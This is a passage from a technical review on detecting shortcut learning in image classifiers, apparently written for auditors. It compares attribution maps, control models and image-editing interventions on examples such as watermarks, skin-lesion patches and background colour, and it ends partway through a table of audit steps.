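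The team tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept scores measure how a class score responds to a property the user defines with example images. These scores detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for exactly those, but not the blur. When the user tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. The team also tried the automated concept discovery that Amara and colleagues used on leaves, but its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the tested examples.

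The second kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image had the tag, more of the top-ranked training images were tagged if the network relied on the tag. But to discover this reliance, an auditor would have to choose a tagged test image and then notice the tags in the top-ranked images.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from these results that maps used to confirm a visible signal should be computed on images that contain the signal, and for the class that goes with it. An auditor who suspects that brown tables go with disease should therefore map the "diseased" score on leaves on brown tables. A map of the "healthy" score on a grey table might not show the problem.

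### Whether people reject a faulty classifier

The same team asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One randomly chosen group heard beforehand about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

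| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who were not warned about the spurious signals, those who saw any of the explanations gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 3, while those who saw only its predictions gave it a 4. The explanations made people more cautious, and the difference was statistically significant, but a 3 is only the middle of the scale. The only median below 3 came from people who knew about the signals and also saw concept scores. SmoothGrad heatmaps, which average the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, produced the same rating with or without the warning.

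This result is less encouraging than that of the wolf and husky experiment, in which the number of students who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three after they saw explanations. But the classifier's flaw in that experiment was obvious enough that many of the students had suspected it beforehand.

### Information in the maps that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures were a poor guide to what maps contain. They made artificial heatmaps, some perfect and others pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise maps 0.965, so a map can score high on that measure even when it contains only noise.

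The Explainer Divergence Score is a different test, which measures how accurately a classifier can tell from a single attribution map whether a network relies on a planted artefact. For each artefact, the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind. The score is its accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks, where 0.5 is guessing. The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the maps came from Integrated Gradients.

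| Artefact | dSprites: all images | dSprites: other classes, no artefact | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: other classes, no artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The scores in the second and fourth columns are surprising. The images used for them did not contain the artefact and came from classes unrelated to it, yet on 3dshapes the second classifier was nearly always right. A person looking at the same maps would see no obvious sign of a problem.

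This shows that a map can contain a trace of an unknown signal. It is consistent with the study of 200 people, since Cardozo and colleagues agree that humans often can't perceive the information. It doesn't give an auditor a usable detector, because the second classifier learned from the maps of 140 networks whose status was known, all with the same artefact that it later had to detect. An auditor usually has one network and doesn't know which cue to plant in the training networks.

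### One watermark, three training sets

In February 2026, Clark and colleagues tested whether a bright area on a map reflects what the network learned or just how the image looks. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a pale, translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped distinguish dogs from cats. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it gave no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

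The networks trained with an informative watermark learned a shortcut. Their AUROC was 92.3 on test images with the same pattern but 79.0 on images where the watermark was uninformative. Networks from the second version scored between 88.6 and 89.2 on all three kinds of test data. A useful map should therefore show the watermark as important for the first group and much less important for the second.

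The team measured the relative importance of the watermark, which compares the average attribution in its W pixels with the average over all D pixels of the image:

- RIW = [(1/W) × Σ |a_i| over the watermark] / [(1/D) × Σ |a_i| over the image]

A value of 2 means that a pixel in the watermark gets twice the average attribution. These are the results for cat photographs with the watermark:

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent from training |
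|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Brightness of the photograph (no network) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same photographs scored between 0.99 and 1.24 across the five attribution methods. All five marked the watermark strongly whenever it was present, whether or not the network had learned anything from it. A plain edge filter, which doesn't use the network, gave a similar value.

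The highest values came from networks trained without watermarked images. Those maps aren't necessarily wrong about influence, because the watermark did affect these networks, whose AUROC fell from 89.8 on clean images to 87.1 when half the images had it. An unfamiliar object can change a network's output even if the network hasn't learned a shortcut, which may be why an auditor finds a strange sticker highlighted on a map.

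Clark and colleagues used R² to measure how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

The second figure needs care because the calculation pools test images with and without the watermark, and the watermark's presence creates so much variation that any other factor looks small. For watermarked images alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that training explained roughly 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19% for the αβ rule. These shares are higher than 2% or 3%, but still too low to judge a single map. If the values follow a bell curve, an auditor who used the RIW of one cat photograph to guess which of these two groups a network belonged to would be right about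 64% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 69% with the αβ rule. Even these rates are optimistic, since the published values average the maps of five networks.

### Brightness as the shortcut

The second half of the study used a cue closer to colour, the overall lightness of photographs of animals and vehicles. The AUROC of the networks that learned this cue fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the label. The team stored the images as hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much attribution the lightness channel received compared with the average of the three channels.

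For four of the five methods, lightness received a larger share of the attribution in brightened test photographs and a smaller share in darkened ones, whether it had been informative in training, uninformative or unaltered. This happened even though the networks had seen equal numbers of darkened and brightened images. A large share for lightness may therefore only reflect the brightness of the photograph.

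This is partly the baseline problem, which here affects a whole channel instead of a dark mole. The darkened images had an average lightness of about one third and the brightened ones about two thirds. With a black baseline and the same average gradient, Integrated Gradients therefore attributes twice as much to lightness in the brightened images. Gradient SHAP and LRP's ε rule are similar in this respect.

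Deconvolution was the exception. When lightness had been uninformative or unaltered in training, its maps showed no noticeable difference between dark, normal and bright photographs. When lightness had been informative, its maps put more attribution on lightness for darkened and brightened photographs than for normal ones. An auditor would want this result, because either extreme was a clue to the class. But the effect was small, and in the watermark study deconvolution was no better than the other methods at distinguishing the first two groups of networks.

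### A background that helps without being a shortcut

A second kind of false alarm would remain even if attribution methods ignored conspicuous features. A network may make good use of an input that says nothing about the label. Suppose a leaf's yellowness is 0.2 if it is healthy and 0.6 if it is diseased, and that evening light adds 0.3 to everything in the photograph. A healthy leaf then measures 0.5 and looks nearly diseased. A grey table in the same photograph measures 0.3, so a good classifier can subtract it:

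- Leaf measurement = leaf's own yellowness + tint of the light
- Table measurement = tint of the light
- Score = leaf measurement − table measurement = leaf's own yellowness

The table influences the score as much as the leaf does, but with the opposite sign. Its colour isn't correlated with disease, yet removing it would make the classifier worse. Because a map of absolute values marks the table and the leaf equally, an auditor could easily and wrongly report the table as a background shortcut.

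Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a network that uses a watermark this way would be unnecessary and might reduce its accuracy. But suppression doesn't explain their own results. It should have made the watermark more important to networks trained with an uninformative watermark than to networks trained without one, and the opposite happened.

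Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* that current explanation methods are unfit for quality control, partly because the field has not defined what a correct explanation is. An earlier benchmark from the same research group, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), used artificial images in which the informative pixels were known. Popular methods often failed to significantly outperform random maps or edge filters.

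*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) makes some progress on suppressors. Its method starts from a simple local model, such as LIME's, and converts the model's weights, which describe how to compute the score, into a description of how each input varies with the score. In the leaf example, the score no longer varies with the tint, so the table would get no attribution. The method produced fewer false positives than others on the *XAI-TRIS* images, but it has not yet been shown to work on photographs of leaves or moles.

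### Maps from networks with random weights

If an attribution map depends on what a network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and recomputed the maps. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

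Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed in the first test, and in the second they still marked plausible parts of the image. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

In Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed, and the rank correlation between the signed maps before and after dropped to zero. Most heatmaps display absolute values, so an auditor using one would miss the signs, which were the part of the map that depended on the network.

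Later work showed that the tests can't be used to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noise passes easily. The reason lies in the formula for SSIM, which for two map patches A and B includes the factor

- (2 × cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant, cov is the covariance and var the variance. Take a variance of 0.04 for both patches and C = 0.0009. If the covariance is 0.02, the factor is 0.51. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is 0.01, which the test counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps are noisy, so they have an advantage that has nothing to do with being right. In a separate test that blurred the regions each map ranked highest, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the network's output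 better than gradient methods did.

Binder and colleagues also showed why a good map may change little when only some of the layers are randomised. If the lower layers barely respond to some part of the image, no choice of weights above them can make it important. In their examples, a lake surface, grass and other even areas were unimportant before and after they randomised the upper layers. So a table may be blank on the map because the early layers respond weakly to flat surfaces.

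The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check. A map that looks the same after full randomisation is still a serious warning, but a change is only weak evidence that the map can be believed.

### How strong the case against the maps is

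Clark and colleagues provide the most direct evidence available on false alarms, and it is strong for the methods they tested. They used the same test images for all networks, confirmed the shortcut by its effect on accuracy, and got similar results when the watermark's position varied. However, several features of the study limit how widely its results apply.

All five methods gave the informative watermark slightly more importance than the uninformative one, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The maps therefore contained some information about the shortcut, but it is unclear whether an auditor can extract it.

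The team also took absolute values and averaged the three colour channels before measuring the maps. This is common practice, but it discards the signs, which were the part of Integrated Gradients most sensitive to the network in the randomisation tests. The watermark's scores for "dog" should be mostly positive if the network had learned to treat it as evidence of a dog, but need not be if the network only detected it. The published results don't show how well signed maps would have separated these two cases.

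Clark and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, arguing that tuning a method requires the right answer, which an auditor doesn't have. They tested only one type of network, a small one with three convolutional layers, and did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or LIME. They also note that they didn't control how much attribution the cats and dogs themselves received.

Other experiments suggest that some maps respond more to training. For example, the OSCAR study by Achara and colleagues used Grad-CAM and found that the audited network's maps grew less similar to the shortcut network's as the training data became more balanced. All the networks were given the same test images, so the appearance of those images can't explain the change.

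*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in training images of dogs and then pasted it onto images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the networks mistook more of these ships for dogs, and a larger share of the top 10% of map pixels fell inside the patch. The patch looked the same throughout, so its appearance can't explain why that share rose.

*Hide and Seek* (2026), a paper on concept explanations, varied the strength of a shortcut in steps from 0% to 100%. At each step s it measured reliance by the accuracy gap:

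- Δ(s) = accuracy on images without the cue − accuracy on images with the cue at rate s

A more negative gap means that the network depends more on the cue. In a comparison that included three variants of a rival method, only the paper's own method produced scores that followed the gap consistently on both datasets. Better methods may therefore exist, but their developers have mostly tested them on shortcuts they planted themselves.

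No direct reply to Clark and colleagues seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and researchers still differ in how they use attribution maps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (April 2026) says heatmaps clearly show that a network exploits a watermark on photographs of faces. The heatmaps could look much the same if the network did not exploit the watermark, though it may well do so. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026) is more cautious. It uses maps to propose regions, then intervenes on those regions inside the trained network to test whether the network's performance changes.

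### Four controls for an audit

These findings suggest comparing every suspicious map with four others. Each comparison removes one innocent explanation for a bright area.

One way to check an attribution map is to compare it with a map of the same photograph without the suspected cue. If the cue is a sticker beside a mole, the auditor edits the photograph to cover the sticker with matching skin, then computes the map again with the same settings and on the same scale. The difference between the two maps shows how much attribution the sticker added to an area that may already have been prominent.

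The second comes from a control model, trained in the same way on data where the cue is unrelated to the label. It shows how much attribution the cue would receive anyway. As a worked example, the table gives the watermark study's figures for the increase in RIW when the team added the watermark to cat photographs.

| Method | Network with the shortcut | Control model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
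| Deconvolution | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| LRP, ε rule | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 1.10 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

An auditor using Integrated Gradients without a control model would see an increase of 0.78 and probably report a shortcut. The control also shows 0.69 of that increase. The remaining 0.09 is real in this case, but an auditor with only one control could not be sure, because two networks with different starting weights can differ by chance. Training several controls shows how large such differences normally are.

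The control model has to be trained on images that contain the cue as often as the audited model's training images did, in every class. Networks trained without the watermark gave it the most attribution, so comparing against them would have made the network with the shortcut seem unusually free of it.

Getting balanced data is often the hardest part. In the earlier example of 1,000 leaves on brown and grey tables, only 50 diseased leaves lie on grey and only 50 healthy ones on brown, so discarding images until all four groups are equal would leave 200. Achara and colleagues, working with faces, needed 2,500 training images of blond men for a balanced set but had only 1,374. They caution that balancing makes the control less likely to learn the shortcut but doesn't guarantee that it won't. When the shortcut is a colour, another option is to keep all the photographs and recolour the tables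 at random, provided that the editing leaves no traces that correlate with the label.

The third comparison is with a network of the same design whose weights are all random. If the random network's map highlights the sticker just as strongly, the audited network's map is not evidence that it learned anything. The auditor should compare both signed and absolute maps. Noise can lower an overall similarity score, so the auditor should also compare the maps in the area of the sticker.

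The last comparison is a map made without any network. For an object with edges, a Laplace filter is enough. It adds the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. A pixel of 0.2 surrounded by pixels of 0.8 gives 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4, while a pixel in an evenly coloured area gives zero. In the watermark study, the filter's increase was 0.72, slightly more than that of the control model with Integrated Gradients. Because the filter gives zero in even areas, it cannot serve as a comparison for a plain table or an overall tint. In those cases, the auditor should compare the attribution with the photograph's raw values, channel by channel, to check whether it simply rises and falls with them.

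| Comparison | Innocent explanation it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same photograph without the cue | The area was already prominent | The edit may leave marks of its own |
| Control model | Networks respond to the cue even when it is uninformative | Needs balanced data and several training runs |
| Random weights | The map reflects the network's design and the image | Noisy maps pass too easily |
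| Edge filter or raw values | The cue is conspicuous or bright | Edge filters miss tints and plain backgrounds |

An auditor of a commercial app that returns only a score can't retrain the network or replace its weights. The auditor can still make occlusion maps with and without the cue and compare them with an edge filter, but these tests can't distinguish a learned shortcut from a reaction to something unfamiliar.

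Before relying on a control model, the auditor should check that its predictions don't depend on the cue. The spurious score can test this for colour as well as for tags. The auditor takes images of leaves on grey tables, keeps those the model classifies as healthy, recolours the tables brown, and counts how many predictions change to "diseased". Calculating the same score for the audited classifier requires no extra images, and it measures how the table's colour affects the predictions without using an attribution map.

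## Proving reliance by changing the image

An intervention test changes one property of a photograph, such as the colour of the table under a leaf, and measures how the classifier's prediction changes. Like occlusion, it needs only the classifier's output.

Every edit changes more than one thing. For example, software that paints skin over a sticker leaves a slightly blurred area, and the classifier may respond to the blur. The auditor therefore pairs each edit with a control that has the same side effects but leaves out the change being tested.

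### Choosing the edit and measuring its effect

| Edit | When it fits | Typical artefact | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the coloured object | The object has clear edges and lies beside the subject | Smeared fill, or a leftover rim of colour | Fill a similar area where there was no object |
| Insert the object in images of the other class | The object appears mostly or only with one class | It hides part of the subject, or is unfamiliar to the network | Fill the same area with plain skin or table |
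| Swap or recolour the background | An object mask is available | Cut-out edges, mismatched light | Use a background from the same class |
| Shift hue or white balance | The suspected cue is an overall tint | Impossible colours, clipped highlights, altered symptoms | Make an equally large shift in a direction unrelated to the label |
| Convert to greyscale | The auditor wants to know whether colour matters at all | Unfamiliar images that still differ in brightness | Give the same grey images to a control model |

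Two numbers summarise the result. P is the classifier's probability for one class, such as "diseased", and n is the number of edited images.

- Flip rate = images whose predicted class changes / n
- Mean change = (1/n) × Σ [P(edited image) − P(original image)]

The flip rate is easy to explain to a doctor or a farmer, but it depends on the threshold. If an edit raises every probability from 0.05 to 0.35 and the threshold is 0.4, the flip rate is zero, even though the mean change is 0.30. The direction of the change also matters, because random disturbance moves some predictions up and others down, whereas a colour cue should move most of them towards the class it is linked to. The spurious score from the hand X-ray study is a flip rate that counts only changes towards the linked class.

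In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), adding a small marker to 9,000 test photographs changed 33.5% of the predictions of a network that had learned to rely on the marker, and 1.2% of the predictions of a matched network without this shortcut.

### Coloured patches beside harmless moles

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, both removed and inserted coloured patches, which they describe as calibration charts. They used 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection of skin photographs. The patches appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, trace the patches to a study of moles in children.

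The classifier was a VGG16 network already trained on other photographs. The team kept its feature layers fixed, trained only the final layers on skin images, and classified a lesion as malignant if the predicted probability of malignancy exceeded 0.4.

They removed the patches by inpainting, in which another network fills a hole in an image with plausible pixels. They trained this network further on skin images without patches. They also widened the masks that marked each patch, because the network might have used a leftover rim of colour to repaint the patch instead of replacing it with skin. The table includes a second classifier, which they trained on the training images with every patch painted out.

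| Test images | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patches | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Same images, patches painted out | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Same images, patches inserted | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |
| All images without patches | Sensitivity / specificity | 0.902 / 0.537 | 0.868 / 0.586 |
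| Same images, random areas painted out | Sensitivity / specificity | 0.870 / 0.559 | 0.793 / 0.632 |

Painting out the patches moved 99.7% of the benign images towards "malignant", and 21.1% crossed the threshold. The last two rows show the control for this edit, in which the team painted out random ellipses of roughly the same shape near the edges of images that had no patch. Specificity rose slightly and sensitivity fell slightly, so inpainting alone made the original classifier a little more likely to predict "benign". Removing the patches had the opposite effect, so the side effects of inpainting can't explain the shift towards "malignant" and may have reduced it.

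The control also revealed a possible second shortcut. Most of the largest changes occurred when an ellipse covered part of a lesion, but a few occurred when an ellipse covered ruler markings, which are more common beside malignant lesions.

For the insertion test, the team pasted patches from benign images into malignant ones. They discarded the images in which a patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361. The sensitivities in the table mean that the classifier detected 320 of these cancers before the edit and 69 after it. The patches therefore made it miss more than three quarters of the cancers it had detected.

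Insertion changed far more predictions than removal because it put a patch, which the classifier associated with harmless moles, next to lesions that looked cancerous. Removal tests whether the classifier can label a mole correctly without the patch, and most of these moles looked harmless anyway. An auditor who only removed patches would have found a moderate rise in false alarms and overlooked the missed cancers.

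### Why the retrained classifier still reacted to patches

After retraining, removing the patches had almost no effect, but inserting them still cut sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. To check whether the patches were hiding useful skin, Nauta and colleagues filled the same areas with inpainted skin. That caused no comparable drop, so the patches themselves caused the loss of sensitivity.

They suggest that the retrained classifier's predictions were unreliable because its training images contained no patches. Painting out the patches removed their correlation with harmless moles, but it didn't train the network to ignore them.

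The fixed feature layers may have contributed. They could still detect strong colours and smooth ovals, but the final layers had no examples from which to learn how to weight those features. This would also explain why 93.4% of the malignant images moved towards "benign", since a patch would activate much the same features every time. The team did not test this.

Penzel and Denzler found that unfamiliar patches don't always have such an effect. They took four networks pretrained on everyday photographs and trained one copy of each on skin images in which half the harmless moles had patches, and another on skin images without patches. They then blended patches into ten melanoma images step by step. The table gives the average absolute change in the output per step, in thousandths.

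| Network | Trained on skin images with patches | Trained on skin images without patches | Everyday photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5.31 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.95 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 5.19 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.08 | 0.16 | 1.29 |

Patches hardly changed the outputs of the networks trained without them, although patches were new to these networks too. Unlike the VGG16 network, they appear to have been trained with all layers adjustable, which may explain the difference. However, the test was small and used only melanomas that the networks with and without the shortcut had both classified correctly.

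Because all the inpainted areas in the training data were in benign images, a network could learn that traces of inpainting mean "benign". Nauta and colleagues saw little evidence of this, but random inpainting lowered the retrained classifier's sensitivity by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the original classifier. A weak new shortcut would produce this kind of difference. They suggest adding randomly inpainted images to the training set if the problem arises.

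Training a network on counterexamples may not remove the whole effect either. In *Stable but Wrong*, further training on images that contradicted the shortcut reduced the flip rate from 33.5% to about 10%, still well above the matched network's 1.2%. An auditor should therefore repeat the insertion test after any repair.

### Swapping or recolouring the background

Cutting a subject out and pasting it onto a new background leaves visible edges and mismatched light. *Noise or Signal* controlled for this by making two versions of each image, one with a background from another image of the same class and one with a background from a random class. Both have the same cut-out edges, so the gap between them measures the effect of the background's class. These are the accuracies of two ResNet-50 networks on nine broad classes:

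| Training data | Original images | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Images of the nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

Both networks lose about 20 points between the original images and random backgrounds, but the control shows that the wrong class of background accounts for less than a third of that loss in one network and more than two thirds in the other. Without the control, the networks would seem to depend equally on the background. The rest of the loss may not all be due to editing, because a same-class swap also breaks the match between an animal and its particular surroundings.

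*HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) used a similar control when swapping parts of ships between photographs. On average, 18% of swaps between ships of different types changed whether the classifier was right. Subtracting the effect of swaps between ships of the same type reduced this to 6%. The subtraction assumes that both kinds of swap leave equally bad artefacts.

When the suspected cue is a colour, replacing the whole background changes too much, because the new table also has different grain and shadows. It is better to keep the table's lightness and change only its hue and saturation inside the mask.

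Mohammad and Younis tested recolouring on networks whose shortcuts they had planted. They tinted hulls red or blue so that the colour matched the label in 90% of the training images. Recolouring the hull flipped 39% of an ordinary network's correct predictions, but only 12% after they retrained its last layer on balanced data. For a planted background colour, the rates were 43% and 14%. For a watermark too small for the networks to learn, they were 8% and 2%.

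Across 35 combinations of network and shortcut, the flip rate correlated at −0.97 with accuracy on images where the shortcut fails. Recolouring therefore ranked the networks well, at least for simple shortcuts known in advance.

### Shifting hue and white balance

An overall tint can't be cut out of a photograph, so the auditor has to shift the colour of the whole image. A white-balance shift, which multiplies red, green and blue by separate factors, is closer to a real change of light than rotating every hue by the same angle. Rotation is a poor method because no lamp or camera has that effect.

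The factors should come from the data. Suppose a grey card measures (0.45, 0.45, 0.40) in typical photographs of healthy leaves and (0.50, 0.45, 0.35) in typical photographs of diseased leaves. To match a healthy leaf's lighting to that of the diseased set, the auditor multiplies red by 1.11 and blue by 0.875 and leaves green unchanged. The healthy green leaf from earlier changes from (0.3, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.33, 0.60, 0.175), and its hue drops from 105° to about 98°.

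The edit therefore makes the leaf itself yellower. If the "diseased" score rises, the classifier may have learned to associate warm light with disease, or it may be using the leaf's colour without correcting for the light. Both are faults, but only the first is a shortcut. Applying the shift separately to the leaf and the background helps to distinguish them. The table shows how the "diseased" score should respond to warmer light.

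| What the classifier does | Whole photograph warmer | Only the leaf warmer | Only the background warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the leaf's colour as it appears | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Uses the background to correct for the light | No change | Rises | Falls |
| Treats warm light as a sign of disease | Rises | Rises | Rises |

White-balance shifts can also clip pixel values. If a shift raises the red value of a white label in a photograph from 0.95 to 1.05, the file stores it as 1, so the auditor should leave out photographs in which many pixels reach the limit. The control is an equally large shift from green to magenta, provided that colour differences in this direction don't correlate with the class label.

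In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured how the overall colour of artificial skin images affects six melanoma classifiers. They changed only the image generator's colour setting. The classifiers' melanoma logits moved by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, and rose by 0.23 to 0.60 for every 10 points of lightness that the image lost. Darkening an image by 10 points would raise a melanoma probability of 40% to between 46% and 55%. The lesions became darker too, and dark pigment is a real sign of melanoma, so this result doesn't prove that the classifiers use the lighting as a shortcut.

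Shifting the colour in several steps can reveal effects that a single edit would miss. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a classifier that estimates age from photographs. As brown hair turns grey, the predicted age may rise, but when the hair is fully white, the classifier may confuse it with platinum blonde and predict a young person again. Comparing only the first and last images would then show no effect.

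The auditor can also show the classifier the cue without the subject. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) did this for three kinds of shortcut, using a coloured patch on a plain background, a background with the object removed and the gap filled in, and a plain image with only the tint. If the classifier assigns these images to the linked class, the cue alone can determine its answer. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence against reliance, as with the enlarged corner patches.

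### Removing shape, texture or colour altogether

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured how much networks depend on shape, texture and colour. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts an object's overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

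The test used 800 everyday photographs in 16 categories. Twenty people also classified the photographs after seeing each for a fifth of a second. The table shows accuracy on the changed images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
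| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues found that local shape mattered most for all the networks, and colour least. This challenges an influential experiment by Geirhos and others, whose images included a cat with an elephant's skin, and in which networks usually followed texture over shape. Burgert and colleagues argue that the earlier experiment measures which cue a network prefers when cues conflict, not how much it needs each one. Removing and inserting skin patches differ in the same way.

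The ranking of shape above texture is less certain than it looks because the edits were not equally strong. By the team's measures, shuffling left 18% of the shape information, whereas the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. The photographs were also unusually easy, since the team mostly chose those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, an average of 24% of accuracy remained after shuffling and 62% after smoothing.

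Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, so the team drew the same grid lines on unshuffled images as a control. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone caused about half of the loss for the ResNet-50 with basic training and two thirds for the one with modern training, but only a seventh for ConvNeXtV2. The effect of an artefact can therefore differ greatly between networks, so the auditor has to measure it for each one.

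Comparing the same edit across different kinds of images avoids some of these problems. The team trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets from each of three fields, and put the results on a common scale:

- Relative accuracy = (accuracy after the edit − 1/K) / (original accuracy − 1/K), where K is the number of classes

Networks for everyday photographs again depended most on local shape. In medical images, removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the datasets. The main exception was chest X-rays, which have no colour. Networks for aerial and satellite images relied most on texture, but colour also mattered. Part of the difference may come from pretraining, because only the networks for everyday photographs were pretrained. With pretrained networks for the aerial images, removing texture or colour reduced performance less.

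An auditor should use balanced accuracy in this formula. Suppose a skin dataset has seven classes, one of which makes up two thirds of the images, and the classifier is right 79% of the time. If the edit makes it predict that class for every image, it will still be right 67% of the time. The formula then gives a relative accuracy of 81%, as if the classifier had lost little accuracy.

### Why greyscale can't separate real colour from spurious colour

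Converting a photograph to greyscale removes the yellow of a diseased leaf and the brown of the table at the same time. A drop in accuracy shows that the classifier was using colour, but not which colour. In this invented example, one classifier relies partly on the yellowing of the leaf and the other partly on the colour of the table:

| Test images | Classifier using leaf colour | Classifier using table colour |
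|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 92% |
| Whole photograph grey | 74% | 74% |
| Only the table grey | 92% | 74% |
| Only the leaf grey | 74% | 92% |

The first two rows are identical, although only one of the classifiers has a shortcut. Using an object mask to make only part of the photograph grey can distinguish the two classifiers, but it can't separate two colours in the same place. PathMNIST, one of the medical datasets that Burgert and colleagues used, contains colorectal tissue tiles. Ignatov and Malivenko predicted the class of these tiles from their average colour alone. A classifier that fails on grey versions of the tiles may have relied on the blue-purple of cell nuclei or on the oversaturated tint of certain classes.

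A small drop doesn't rule out a colour shortcut either. The usual formula for grey is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. This gives the healthy leaf a grey value of 0.46 and the yellowing leaf 0.67, so a network could still tell them apart by brightness. A brown table with RGB values (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes a grey of 0.44, which is still distinct from the grey of a lighter slate table.

Burgert and colleagues also shuffled the three colour channels, which reduced their skin classifier's performance more than converting the images to greyscale did. Shuffling can turn the yellowing leaf turquoise (0.2, 0.8, 0.7; hue 170°), so some of the extra drop may come from unnatural colours, as when an auditor blanks a channel.

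### The steps from a colour cue to a proven shortcut

An auditor needs four findings to show that a classifier relies on a colour cue and that this matters in practice. Establishing them in order saves work, because the auditor can use each one to decide what to test next.

| Step | Finding | What it shows by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The colour correlates with the label in the training images | A classifier could use it |
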